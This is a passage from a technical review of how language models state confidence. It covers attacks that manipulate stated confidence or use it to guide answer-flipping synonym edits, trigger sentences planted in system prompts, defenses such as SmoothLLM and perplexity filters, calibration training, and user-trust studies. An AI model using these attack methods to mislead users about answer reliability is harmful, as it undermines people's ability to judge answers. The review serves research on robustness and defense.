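On the other two sets, both averages fell by a few points. The paper uses rank correlations across questions to conclude that attacks make the two kinds of confidence agree less. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation fell in only seven of the 12 comparisons and rose in the other five.

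The correlations before the attacks are also inconsistent. On StrategyQA they range from −0.52 to 0.07, although they should be about the same whichever attack comes next, because the model and the unaltered questions are the same. Differences that large make it impossible to interpret much smaller changes after an attack.

### Attacks that raise confidence

All these searches try to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks could also raise it, but by less, because the models are already so confident. That is true of average confidence, since a model at 95% can rise by only 5 points.

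Small increases can still do more harm than large drops. Suppose a service accepts answers with at least 90% confidence, and a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. Of the wrong answers, 60 have 95% confidence and 40 have 80%. An attack that raises the confidence of those 40 answers to 90% would increase average confidence by only 0.4 points, but the service would accept all 100 wrong answers instead of 60.

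Lowering a model's stated confidence usually just wastes time, because someone has to check a good answer or ask again, but raising it can lead people to accept a bad answer without checking. A tester could run the same search to raise confidence instead, starting only from wrong answers, and count how many cross the threshold. Confidence per step would have the most room to rise, since it averaged about 60% on two of the three question sets.

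### Using confidence to find wrong answers

An attacker may use a model's stated confidence only as a guide to changing its answer. Attackers of closed models usually see only the answer, so when an edit leaves it unchanged, they can't tell whether the edit has brought the model closer to a mistake. A fall in confidence indicates that it has. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) tested this approach on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in *Confidence Elicitation*.

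The confidence measure is finer than a single stated number. The model gives up to 20 guesses at the answer, then rates each one from "lowest" to "highest" in a second call. The program converts each rating to one to five points and adds up the points for each answer. For example, 15 guesses of "positive" rated "high" earn 60 points, and five guesses of "negative" rated "low" earn 10, so "positive" gets about 86%, ignoring some small constants in the formula. If one guess switches from "positive" to a "negative" rated "low", confidence in "positive" falls to about 82%. The attacker can use small drops like this to guide the attack, which would be impossible if the model stated 95% every time.

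The search selects up to five words in a text and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a substitution if the model's confidence in its current answer falls and the new text remains similar enough to the original. The table shows the share of correct answers that the attack changed, next to the best result among three attacks that didn't use confidence.

| Model and question set | Guided by confidence | Best other attack |
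|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 (movie reviews) | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, AG News (news topics) | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B, AG News | 38.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 39.3% | 31.0% |

The guided attack outperformed the others in all six cases, sometimes narrowly. Its successful attacks also needed fewer queries. With Llama on movie reviews, for example, they needed 26, compared with 83 for SSPAttack, the strongest alternative there. But over all attempts, including failures, the guided attack averaged 22 queries and SSPAttack averaged 11.

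This is reasonable evidence that confidence helps an attacker, but the attacks also search differently. SSPAttack first changes many words and then undoes as many changes as it can, whereas the guided attack starts from the original text and adds changes. A cleaner test would rerun the guided search with the confidence figures shuffled. If it still succeeded as often, the search method would explain its success.

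Some of the altered texts are also poor paraphrases. In one film review, "a refreshingly serious look" at young women became "a blithely serious heed", and the model's verdict changed from positive to negative. A human reader might well hesitate over the new wording too.

Formento and colleagues' results don't clearly support their suggestion that better calibrated models will be easier to attack this way. Llama's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well on movie reviews, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the attack succeeded least often there. It succeeded most often on StrategyQA, where the AUROC was only 0.66. Question difficulty probably matters more. Llama got 60% of the StrategyQA questions right, not far above guessing, so small edits could easily change its answers.

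Their work also helps check whether the model's answers were read correctly. Llama-3-8B classified 91% of movie reviews correctly in their tests, but only 44% to 62% of the unedited AdvGLUE reviews in Obadinma and Zhu's. The two sets of reviews aren't identical, but the gap is large for a task where guessing gets 50%.

### How stated confidence can be both steady and easy to attack

In Xia and colleagues' rewording test, stated confidence had an average robustness score of about 0.99. Obadinma and Zhu call stated confidence vulnerable. The two findings are compatible, partly because the studies use different scales.

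With two prompts, the robustness score falls by only half the change in confidence. The attack that kept answers fixed lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 5.0 points on average, which gives a score of 0.975. For Llama, a drop of 9.2 points gives 0.954. Both attacks would look minor on this scale, even though the drops on affected questions averaged 10.5 points for GPT-3.5 and 26.4 for Llama.

The measured drop in confidence also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each small edit has a 5% chance of lowering confidence by 20 points and otherwise does nothing. One random edit per question would then lower average confidence by 1 point, for a robustness score of 0.995. A program that tried ten independent edits per question would find a harmful one for 40% of questions, lowering average confidence by 8 points.

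These invented numbers are close to the real results for the substitute, swap or remove attack, which lowered confidence on 43% of questions and by 7.6 points overall. The match shows that a model whose confidence rarely moves under a random edit can still be easy to attack. The true rate may not be 5%, though, because real edits aren't independent and the attack combines them.

The two experiments also changed different parts of the prompt, so an engineer can't use either result to predict the other. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction to answer, while the attacks altered questions, worked examples and the definition of confidence.

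A tester can connect the rewording and attack tests by running both on the same part of the prompt and reporting the drop after one, five and 25 attempts. The drop after one attempt estimates the effect of an ordinary edit, and the drop after 25 shows what a persistent attacker could achieve. With 200 questions, 25 attempts take about 5,000 calls for each elicitation procedure that needs only one reply. Measuring the noise floor for the same number of attempts takes about 5,000 more.

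## Making stated confidence more robust

Researchers have tested most remedies for unreliable stated confidence only on ordinary prompts. The exceptions are a few defenses that counter attacks by filtering or rewriting the prompt before the model reads it.

### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defenses on Llama-3-8B against their natural-sentence triggers, which are optimized sentences that lower confidence when an attacker adds them to the system prompt. Two defenses rewrite the system prompt, and the other two try to detect and block altered prompts.

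- Paraphrasing: GPT-3.5 rewords the system prompt, including any trigger, in under 200 words.
- SmoothLLM: a program makes five copies of the system prompt, replaces 10% of the characters in each with random ones, runs all five, and reports the commonest answer with the average confidence.
- Perplexity filter: a program rejects prompts whose wording a language model finds too improbable.
- LLM-Guard: a security toolkit, used here for its gibberish detector, rejects prompts that look like nonsense.

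Defenses that rewrite the prompt changed stated confidence on ordinary prompts more than the attack did on undefended ones. Across three question sets and three elicitation procedures, the attack's triggers lowered average confidence by 3.9 points when no defense was used. On prompts without triggers, paraphrasing changed average confidence by 6.1 points and SmoothLLM by 5.2, counting both increases and decreases. The largest change was on StrategyQA, where paraphrasing clean prompts raised Llama's average confidence by 25 points.

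The likely reason is that the system prompt includes the request for confidence and an example reply at 80%. Rewording the system prompt therefore creates a new elicitation prompt, which can change the stated confidence on its own. SmoothLLM also garbles the text, since replacing 10% of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵).

Paraphrasing is also unlikely to remove these triggers, because they work through their meaning. One is an instruction to convey uncertainty and doubt and to respond conservatively to unfamiliar data, and a good paraphrase would preserve it.

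Obadinma and Zhu conclude that both rewriting defenses are largely ineffective, because confidence still differs from its original level afterwards. This is a little harsh on SmoothLLM, since a service that runs it on every prompt should compare attacked prompts with clean ones that have been through the same process. Measured this way, SmoothLLM roughly halved the drop in confidence caused by the triggers, from 3.9 to 1.9 points on Llama and from 7.7 to 3.4 on GPT-3.5. However, it takes five times as many calls, and the service would need to reset its confidence threshold. The same comparison isn't reliable for paraphrasing, because the published percentages suggest that its results cover only some of the attacked prompts.

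The filters missed most of the prompts whose triggers had lowered confidence. The perplexity filter caught 26% of them on average, and LLM-Guard caught 22%. GPT-4 had helped write these triggers as ordinary sentences, so little about them looked improbable. Against triggers made of random words, the perplexity filter caught between 86% and 100%. The researchers had set its threshold so that it would reject none of their clean prompts, so it might well reject some new ones.

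For GPT-3.5, the researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each prompt was gibberish or encouraged low confidence. On average, GPT-4 flagged 7% of the attacked prompts and 5% of the clean ones. On TruthfulQA with confidence stated for each step, it flagged 19% of the clean prompts but 6% of the attacked ones.

These experiments covered triggers in the system prompt, not edits to the question. A company that writes its own system prompt can protect it more simply by comparing it with a stored copy before each call. That would stop later tampering, but it wouldn't help if a developer had copied a bad prompt in the first place. Questions and retrieved documents come from outside and have no trusted copy, so they need another defense.

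### Averaging over wordings and samples

A service can also ask the same question in several wordings and average the confidence figures. An early method of this kind, *SPUQ* (2024), rewords the input, inserts extra tokens or changes the system message, and also varies the randomness of the replies. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its formula for averaging stated confidence:

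C = (1/(M + 1)) Σ c(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs from i = 0 to M. The original prompt is x₀, the M others are altered versions, and c is the confidence the model states in its answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. Like the average of three replies described earlier, this formula can count confidence in the answer 1871 as confidence in the answer 1869. Another version of SPUQ avoids this problem by measuring how well the original answer agrees with the answers to the altered prompts.

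A small calculation shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose each stated confidence is the true chance of being right, plus an overconfidence *b* that every wording shares, plus an effect of the particular wording with standard deviation *s*. If the wording effects are independent, the average over *n* wordings has this expected squared error:

error² = b² + s²/n

Averaging a model's stated confidence over several wordings of a question makes it much steadier but hardly more accurate when most of the error is shared across wordings. For example, if the shared overconfidence is 20 points and wording effects have a standard deviation of 10, averaging over ten wordings reduces the root-mean-square error only from 22.4 points to 20.2. The average gap between the figures given to two users who word the question differently falls much more, from 11.3 points to about 3.6.

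Real paraphrases help less, because a program derives them all from one user's question. If half the variance comes from features that the paraphrases share, averaging over ten of them would still leave two users 8.4 points apart on average. The service writes the elicitation prompt itself, so it can keep one wording instead of averaging over several.

Averaging a model's stated confidence over repeated runs of one prompt helps even less if the runs already agree. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model assess the same answer several times and averaged the confidence figures. Calibration improved only modestly, because the model usually gave a similar figure each time.

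A service can reduce overconfidence by comparing the model's confidence in its answer with its confidence in the alternatives. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes one such method, DINCO, where the model generates several alternative answers and states its confidence in each separately. The paper reports evidence that models are "suggestible", meaning that they are more likely to accept a claim when they have less information about it. High confidence in the alternatives is therefore a sign that the model's confidence in its original answer may be too high.

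In a simplified version, suppose a model states 90% confidence in the answer 1869, 80% in 1871 and 70% in 1867. Only one of them can be right, but the figures add up to 240%. Dividing by that total gives 1869 a corrected confidence of 37.5%. If another wording lowered all three figures by 20 points, the corrected confidence would be 38.9%, so the correction would remove most of the effect of the wording. If the model stated 95% for all three, each would get 33%, which wouldn't help identify the right answer.

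DINCO also considers how well generated answers agree. It outperformed existing methods on two sets of short factual questions and one test of longer replies. Those tests used ordinary questions, so researchers still need to test whether the cancellation holds when prompts are reworded. The method needs an extra model call for each alternative answer.

### Showing a model its own record

A model might correct its overconfidence if it could see how often it had been wrong. Fang, Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in *REHEARSE*, a method that changes only the prompt. The model first answers 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA and gives a confidence between 25% and 99% for each. It receives a score based on its confidence *c*:

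score if right = 30 × log₂(4c)

score if wrong = 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

A right answer at 90% earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The program then records the model's answer, confidence and score for every round, with a label such as "overconfident". It puts this record before each new question and asks the model to think step by step.

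Fang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, o3-mini, Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20B on MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130, but the record was not the main reason for the drop.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
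| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Asking for reasoning accounted for about 80% of the improvement, largely because it raised accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, Llama got 13% of the problems right with the plain prompt and 82% with the full method. Its stated confidence looked better calibrated mainly because more of its answers were correct.

The gains were small for the two models that reason by default. ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.087 for o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.139 for gpt-oss-20B, and both models became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Current frontier models also reason before they answer, so their gains will probably be smaller than the headline figure.

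It's also unclear whether the scores matter. Fang and colleagues tried a second rule that awards c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They call this rule strictly proper, but it isn't. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 0.25), so the best strategy is to state maximum confidence whenever *p* is above 50%. Yet this rule worked almost as well as the first, with an ECE only 0.011 higher on average. The models may have been responding to the list of mistakes or to the word "overconfident" rather than to the scores.

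The record makes every prompt longer, but a shorter one may be enough. Llama's ECE on GSM8K was 0.077 with ten rounds and 0.106 with 50. A record of 100 rounds worsened its calibration on MMLU-Pro.

The experiments used new questions but no reworded or adversarial prompts. The record contains many confidence figures, and models sometimes copy figures from a prompt, so including the record could make stated confidence more fragile. A useful control would give the model another model's record. If calibration improved just as much, the model would be reacting to a general warning rather than learning about its own errors.

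### Recalibrating on known answers

Recalibration corrects a model's stated confidence without changing the model. An engineer collects questions with known answers, measures how often the model is right at each stated confidence, and replaces the stated confidence with the measured accuracy. A common version, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to accuracy using only two parameters, a scale and a shift.

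A correction that replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level can make calibration worse when the prompt is reworded. Suppose that under wording A a model is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and 60% of the time when it states 85%. The correction therefore turns 95% into 80% and 85% into 60%. Wording B produces the same answers but lowers every stated confidence by ten points. The answers that are right 80% of the time now have a stated confidence of 85%, which the correction turns into 60%. This leaves the model 20 points underconfident on these answers, when it would have been only 5 points overconfident without the correction.

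Kim and Kang found much larger shifts in token probabilities when they changed only the text before each answer. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a guess and its probability. After the bare question, it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the second prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. A correction fitted to the bare question would therefore usually raise the second prompt's probabilities when they should be lowered. The average AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of answers by probability changed, and no single rescaling could convert one set of probabilities into the other.

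This is indirect evidence about stated confidence, which Kim and Kang held fixed in this comparison. The same kind of failure occurred in the message-sorting experiment described earlier, where the guarantee for confidence thresholds chosen on clean messages no longer held on messages with typing errors.

Recalibration can also make confidence look more robust than it is. Xia and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the token probabilities of answers to SciQ and PopQA questions.

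| Measure | SciQ, before | SciQ, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to rewording | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity to a different answer | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The robustness score rose because the correction narrowed the range of stated confidence, which also removed most of the difference in confidence between answers with different meanings. The order of the answers stayed the same, so AUROC didn't change. Recalibration also can't help a model that states 95% for everything, because it can only replace 95% with another constant.

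Fitting one correction to a mixture of wordings is safer, but it is a compromise. In the example above, answers stated with 85% confidence are right 60% of the time under wording A and 80% under wording B. With equal numbers of answers from each, the correction would return 70%, which is 10 points too high for A and 10 points too low for B. A service that controls the wording should fit a correction to that wording and refit it whenever the prompt or the model changes. This requires a fresh set of questions with known answers, probably several hundred.

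### Training with a scoring rule

Developers often train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no incentive to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the result *y* (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

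reward = y − (q − y)²

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to one line:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with another proper scoring rule might not work. With the logarithmic score, for example, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

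Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that some answers would be uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
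|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence after ordinary reward training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability after ordinary training | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe of the internal states after ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier model | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

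The model with ordinary training was right 63.0% of the time on HotpotQA and 53.9% on the unfamiliar sets. Its ECE is the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, and its AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with this. RLCR greatly improved both calibration and discrimination, while accuracy fell slightly to 62.1% on HotpotQA and rose to 56.2% on the unfamiliar sets.

The improvement carried over only partly to new questions, where ECE was 0.21, about half that of the untrained model but seven times the figure for HotpotQA. After training on mathematics problems instead, ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A variant that was first trained on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had an ECE of 0.18 on the other subjects, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% for the untrained model.

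The reward improved calibration more than the request to think about uncertainty did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its doubts lowered its ECE on unfamiliar datasets only from 0.46 to 0.39. Even without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on those datasets was 0.26, and it used about 40% fewer tokens.

Damani and colleagues didn't reword or attack the prompts in their main experiments, but they checked some related kinds of consistency. When the RLCR model assessed the same answer repeatedly, its confidence usually varied little. When it gave several conflicting answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to roughly 100%, as they should. On unfamiliar questions, the total was often higher, so the model was still overconfident in answers that couldn't all be right.

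This reward could train a model to state the same confidence however a question is worded, if training included several versions of each question. The expected penalty is (q − p)², and its average over many wordings is the squared bias plus the variance of the stated confidence. Any variation caused by wording therefore lowers the reward, so the developer doesn't need a separate penalty for inconsistency. A fair test would leave some types of rewording out of training and check whether the improvement carried over to them.

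Training requires access to the model's weights and thousands of questions with checkable answers, so customers of closed models have to rely on the developer to do it.

### Using other kinds of confidence

A service may do better by replacing stated confidence with another measure of confidence. Xia and colleagues also tested other measures under reworded instructions. The table gives the results for PopQA, where stated confidence was worst calibrated.

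| Source of the confidence | Robustness | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Probability of the token "True" | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Probe that reads the answer too | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

All four alternatives shifted more than stated confidence when the instruction changed, but they were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For most purposes, that improvement outweighs the loss of stability. Results on SciQ were similar but with a smaller gap, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.75 for the alternatives and 0.64 for stated confidence.

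The probes are small classifiers trained on the model's internal states. They have an advantage here because their training questions came from the same sets as the test questions. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a probe's ECE rose from 0.10 on familiar questions to 0.38 on unfamiliar ones, where its AUROC was close to chance. The probe that takes only the question as input also assigns the same confidence to every answer to that question, like the simulated estimator described earlier.

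In Matta and colleagues' experiment, agreement between repeated answers identified errors better than the two other measures, but answers also agree when a model makes the same mistake every time.

Combining agreement among answers with their stated confidence can also help. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from the RLCR model and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, which was more accurate than a plain majority vote or choosing the most confident answer. For example, if two answers are 1869, at 60% and 50%, and one is 1871, at 95%, the weighted vote favors 1869 by 110 to 95, even though the most confident answer is 1871.

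A disagreement between two measures of confidence might also reveal an attack. On StrategyQA, for example, Obadinma and Zhu's attacks lowered Llama's stated confidence but not the token probability of its answer. But the two were already 49 points apart before the attack, so an alarm triggered by any large gap would also go off on ordinary prompts. The alarm would have to be triggered only by gaps that are unusually large for the model and kind of question.

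## Reporting confidence to the people who rely on it

A company can let each person judge a model's stated confidence, or it can set a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a reviewer. The effects of a rule are easier to work out because the same confidence figure always leads to the same action.

### Review thresholds

Suppose a company has a reviewer check every answer with a stated confidence below 80%. In the ten-answer example, the model stated 95% for six answers, 90% for two and 70% for two, and one answer in each group was wrong. The reviewer checks the two answers at 70% and finds one of the three errors. After the rewording, the model states 95% for all ten answers, so the reviewer checks none of them and the company accepts all three errors.

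The best threshold depends on costs. If checking an answer costs $5 and accepting a wrong one costs $25, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5/25, or 20%. For a calibrated model, that means checking any answer with stated confidence below 80%. The table shows the results for the example model, assuming the reviewer spots every error.

| Rule | Answers checked | Errors accepted | Cost |
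|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80%, original wording | 2 | 2 | $60 |
| Below 80%, reworded | 0 | 3 | $75 |
| Below 95%, original wording | 4 | 1 | $45 |
| Below 95%, reworded | 0 | 3 | $75 |
| Check everything | 10 | 0 | $50 |

The 80% rule costs more than checking everything, because the answers given with 90% confidence were right only half the time. Raising the threshold to 95% fixes this for the original wording but not for the reworded prompt.

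When confidence figures cluster at a few values, the number of reviews can also jump. If a different rewording lowered all the original figures by 15 points, the 80% rule would send four answers to the reviewer, but a drop of 16 points would send all ten.

A confidence threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* compares 12 models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4 averaged 84% confidence and got 66% of the questions right, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence and got 74% right. A rule that sends answers below 80% confidence for review would probably flag more of GPT-4o's answers than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4o made fewer errors. Across all 12 models, average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, so few thresholds would have separated them well.

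A company can keep the workload steady by reviewing a fixed share of answers, such as the least confident fifth. In the example, this selects the same two answers under the original wording. After the rewording, all ten answers tie, so the company would have to pick two at random and would find 0.6 errors on average. It should also check a random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept, since that is the only way to notice that answers at 95% have become less reliable.

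### How people respond to confidence

People tend to trust an answer more when the system sounds sure of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 participants made decisions with advice from an AI system. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.88 when the system's certainty was high and 5.63 when it was low. It averaged 5.82 when the advice was correct and 5.68 when it was incorrect. Both effects are modest, but the system's certainty affected participants' confidence more than its correctness did.

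*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. The study's 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Confidence computed from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of questions.

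The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' estimates were higher when the phrase expressed more confidence. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To test whether better hedging would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for explanations whose wording happened to match the model's token-probability confidence. Participants' estimates in this subset were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants rejected the model's answer 18% of the time, and their replacements were right 33% of the time,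 compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. One group worked without AI. The others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

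| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points compared with AI answers without hedges, a statistically significant difference. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges also said they were less willing to use the system, and they still did no better than people without AI.

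The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. The hedges can't have helped by showing which answers were wrong, because the researchers placed them at random.

Hedging without regard to whether an answer is right helps people when half the answers are wrong, but it could hurt them when the AI is more accurate. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, hedging an answer at random would lower their accuracy on it from 87.3% to 85.5%. Kim and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, so the exact figures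 are uncertain.

Xu, Song and Lee also found a sign that tone matters apart from information. In their study, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with a simulated AI assistant that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the assistant was. If the same tone works best for both accurate and inaccurate assistants, it probably isn't helping people decide which to trust.

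A numerical score has less support than a first-person hedge. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw different displays:

- A bar for the whole answer, based on the model's stated confidence, made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the model.
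- Separate scores for each reasoning step also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and led them to do fewer internet searches and check fewer sources.
- Highlighting on uncertain words, based on token probabilities, made people agree with the model more.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The reduction in checking is worrying because people seem to have relied on the scores instead. The experiment can't show whether the amount of detail caused these differences, since the displays also differed in their graphics and in how uncertainty was calculated. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for accuracy to improve, but participants in the earlier hedging experiment improved on questions from the same medical collection.

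### Losing trust after confident mistakes

Those experiments didn't let people learn from the system's record. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) did, using a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an answer and a confidence figure from a simulated AI. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

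One group saw an AI whose confidence was reliable throughout. A second group saw the AI give wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence on questions 11 to 15, after which it behaved normally again. These five answers lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5 and the share of correct judgments from 89% to 78%. A third group instead saw five right answers with 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.0 cents for the group that saw confident mistakes and 5.2 cents for the group that saw no misleading answers.

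A second experiment varied the number of confident mistakes. A single mistake had no statistically clear effect on bets, while three or more lowered them. People who saw five mistakes partly recovered their judgment, correctly judging 90% of the last 20 answers compared with 92% in the group that saw none, but they still bet 5.3 cents instead of 6.8. In another experiment, confident mistakes on mathematics or trivia also lowered bets on the other subject, though by less.

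The AI's confidence in this game separated right answers from wrong ones much better than real models' confidence usually does. Dhuliawala and colleagues call its normal answers calibrated, but they set its confidence between 45% and 85% for right answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones. Any normal answer above 55% was therefore right and any below 45% was wrong, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96. Participants could learn a simple rule that almost never failed, so a few confident mistakes must have surprised them. Users of a model that states 95% for everything may never come to trust the figure that much.

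### Whether anyone has tested unstable confidence

All these experiments varied how confident the system sounded or how well its confidence matched its accuracy. None varied robustness, which would have meant letting people see the confidence in one answer change after a harmless rewording.

The experiments on hedges cover part of the problem. Some people saw an answer with "I'm not sure" and others saw the same answer without it, as might happen to two users who worded a question differently. People responded to the hedge, so unstable confidence would probably lead users to treat the same answer differently. Small changes of phrase may be enough. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of the time after "I'm quite sure it's".

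It's less clear what people do when they notice the instability. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants gave the same answer as a model 75% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time when its response was inconsistent. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) reports that showing people several responses to one question had no significant effect on their perceptions. Some participants compared the responses to check them, and some saw disagreement as a sign of broader knowledge. Both experiments concern inconsistent content, so people might react differently to an answer that stays the same while its stated confidence drops from 90% to 70%.

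To test directly whether unstable confidence figures lower trust, researchers could show two groups the same answers to the same questions, with each question asked in two wordings. The confidence figure would stay the same between wordings for one group and move by up to 20 points for the other, but both sets of figures would have the same average, calibration and AUROC. Participants would bet on the answers, which would show whether instability lowers trust and, if so, whether it does so only for the answers affected. A third group would see just one wording of each question, to show how much of the effect depends on noticing the change.

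### The dispute over showing confidence

Many researchers want models to communicate their uncertainty because people can't otherwise tell a well-founded answer from a fluent guess. Obadinma and Zhu call robust stated confidence crucial for transparency. The objection is that an unstable or uninformative number looks like a measurement and gives people false assurance.

The betting game provides the best evidence for showing people the AI's confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time, so a person who believed every answer would have judged 70% correctly. With an informative confidence figure, people judged about 90% correctly, close to the best possible result of 91%. This large benefit depends on how well the figure separates right answers from wrong ones. In the ten-answer example, where AUROC is 0.69, the figure wouldn't improve a person's judgments. Even the answers given 70% confidence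 were right half the time, so a person could do no better than believe all ten. The figure could still help them decide which answers to check first.

Supporters can also point out that people give and use imperfect confidence judgments all the time. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compares models with people over five studies and concludes that their confidence judgments are about equally accurate, though both tended to be overconfident. But the models were less consistent at revising their judgments after experience with a task, which is a reason not to rely on their confidence in quite the same way as a colleague's.

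The strongest evidence on the other side is that stated confidence often says little about whether the answer is right. In the clinical comparison, confidence differed by less than two points between right and wrong answers. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* covers a newer model, ChatGPT-5, whose accuracy was 79% after a correction for guessing. The correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was −0.09, which isn't significantly different from zero. The reported significance level implies a sample of only about 90 questions, but even with so few, a true correlation much above 0.12 is unlikely. As described earlier, stated confidence can also predict whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

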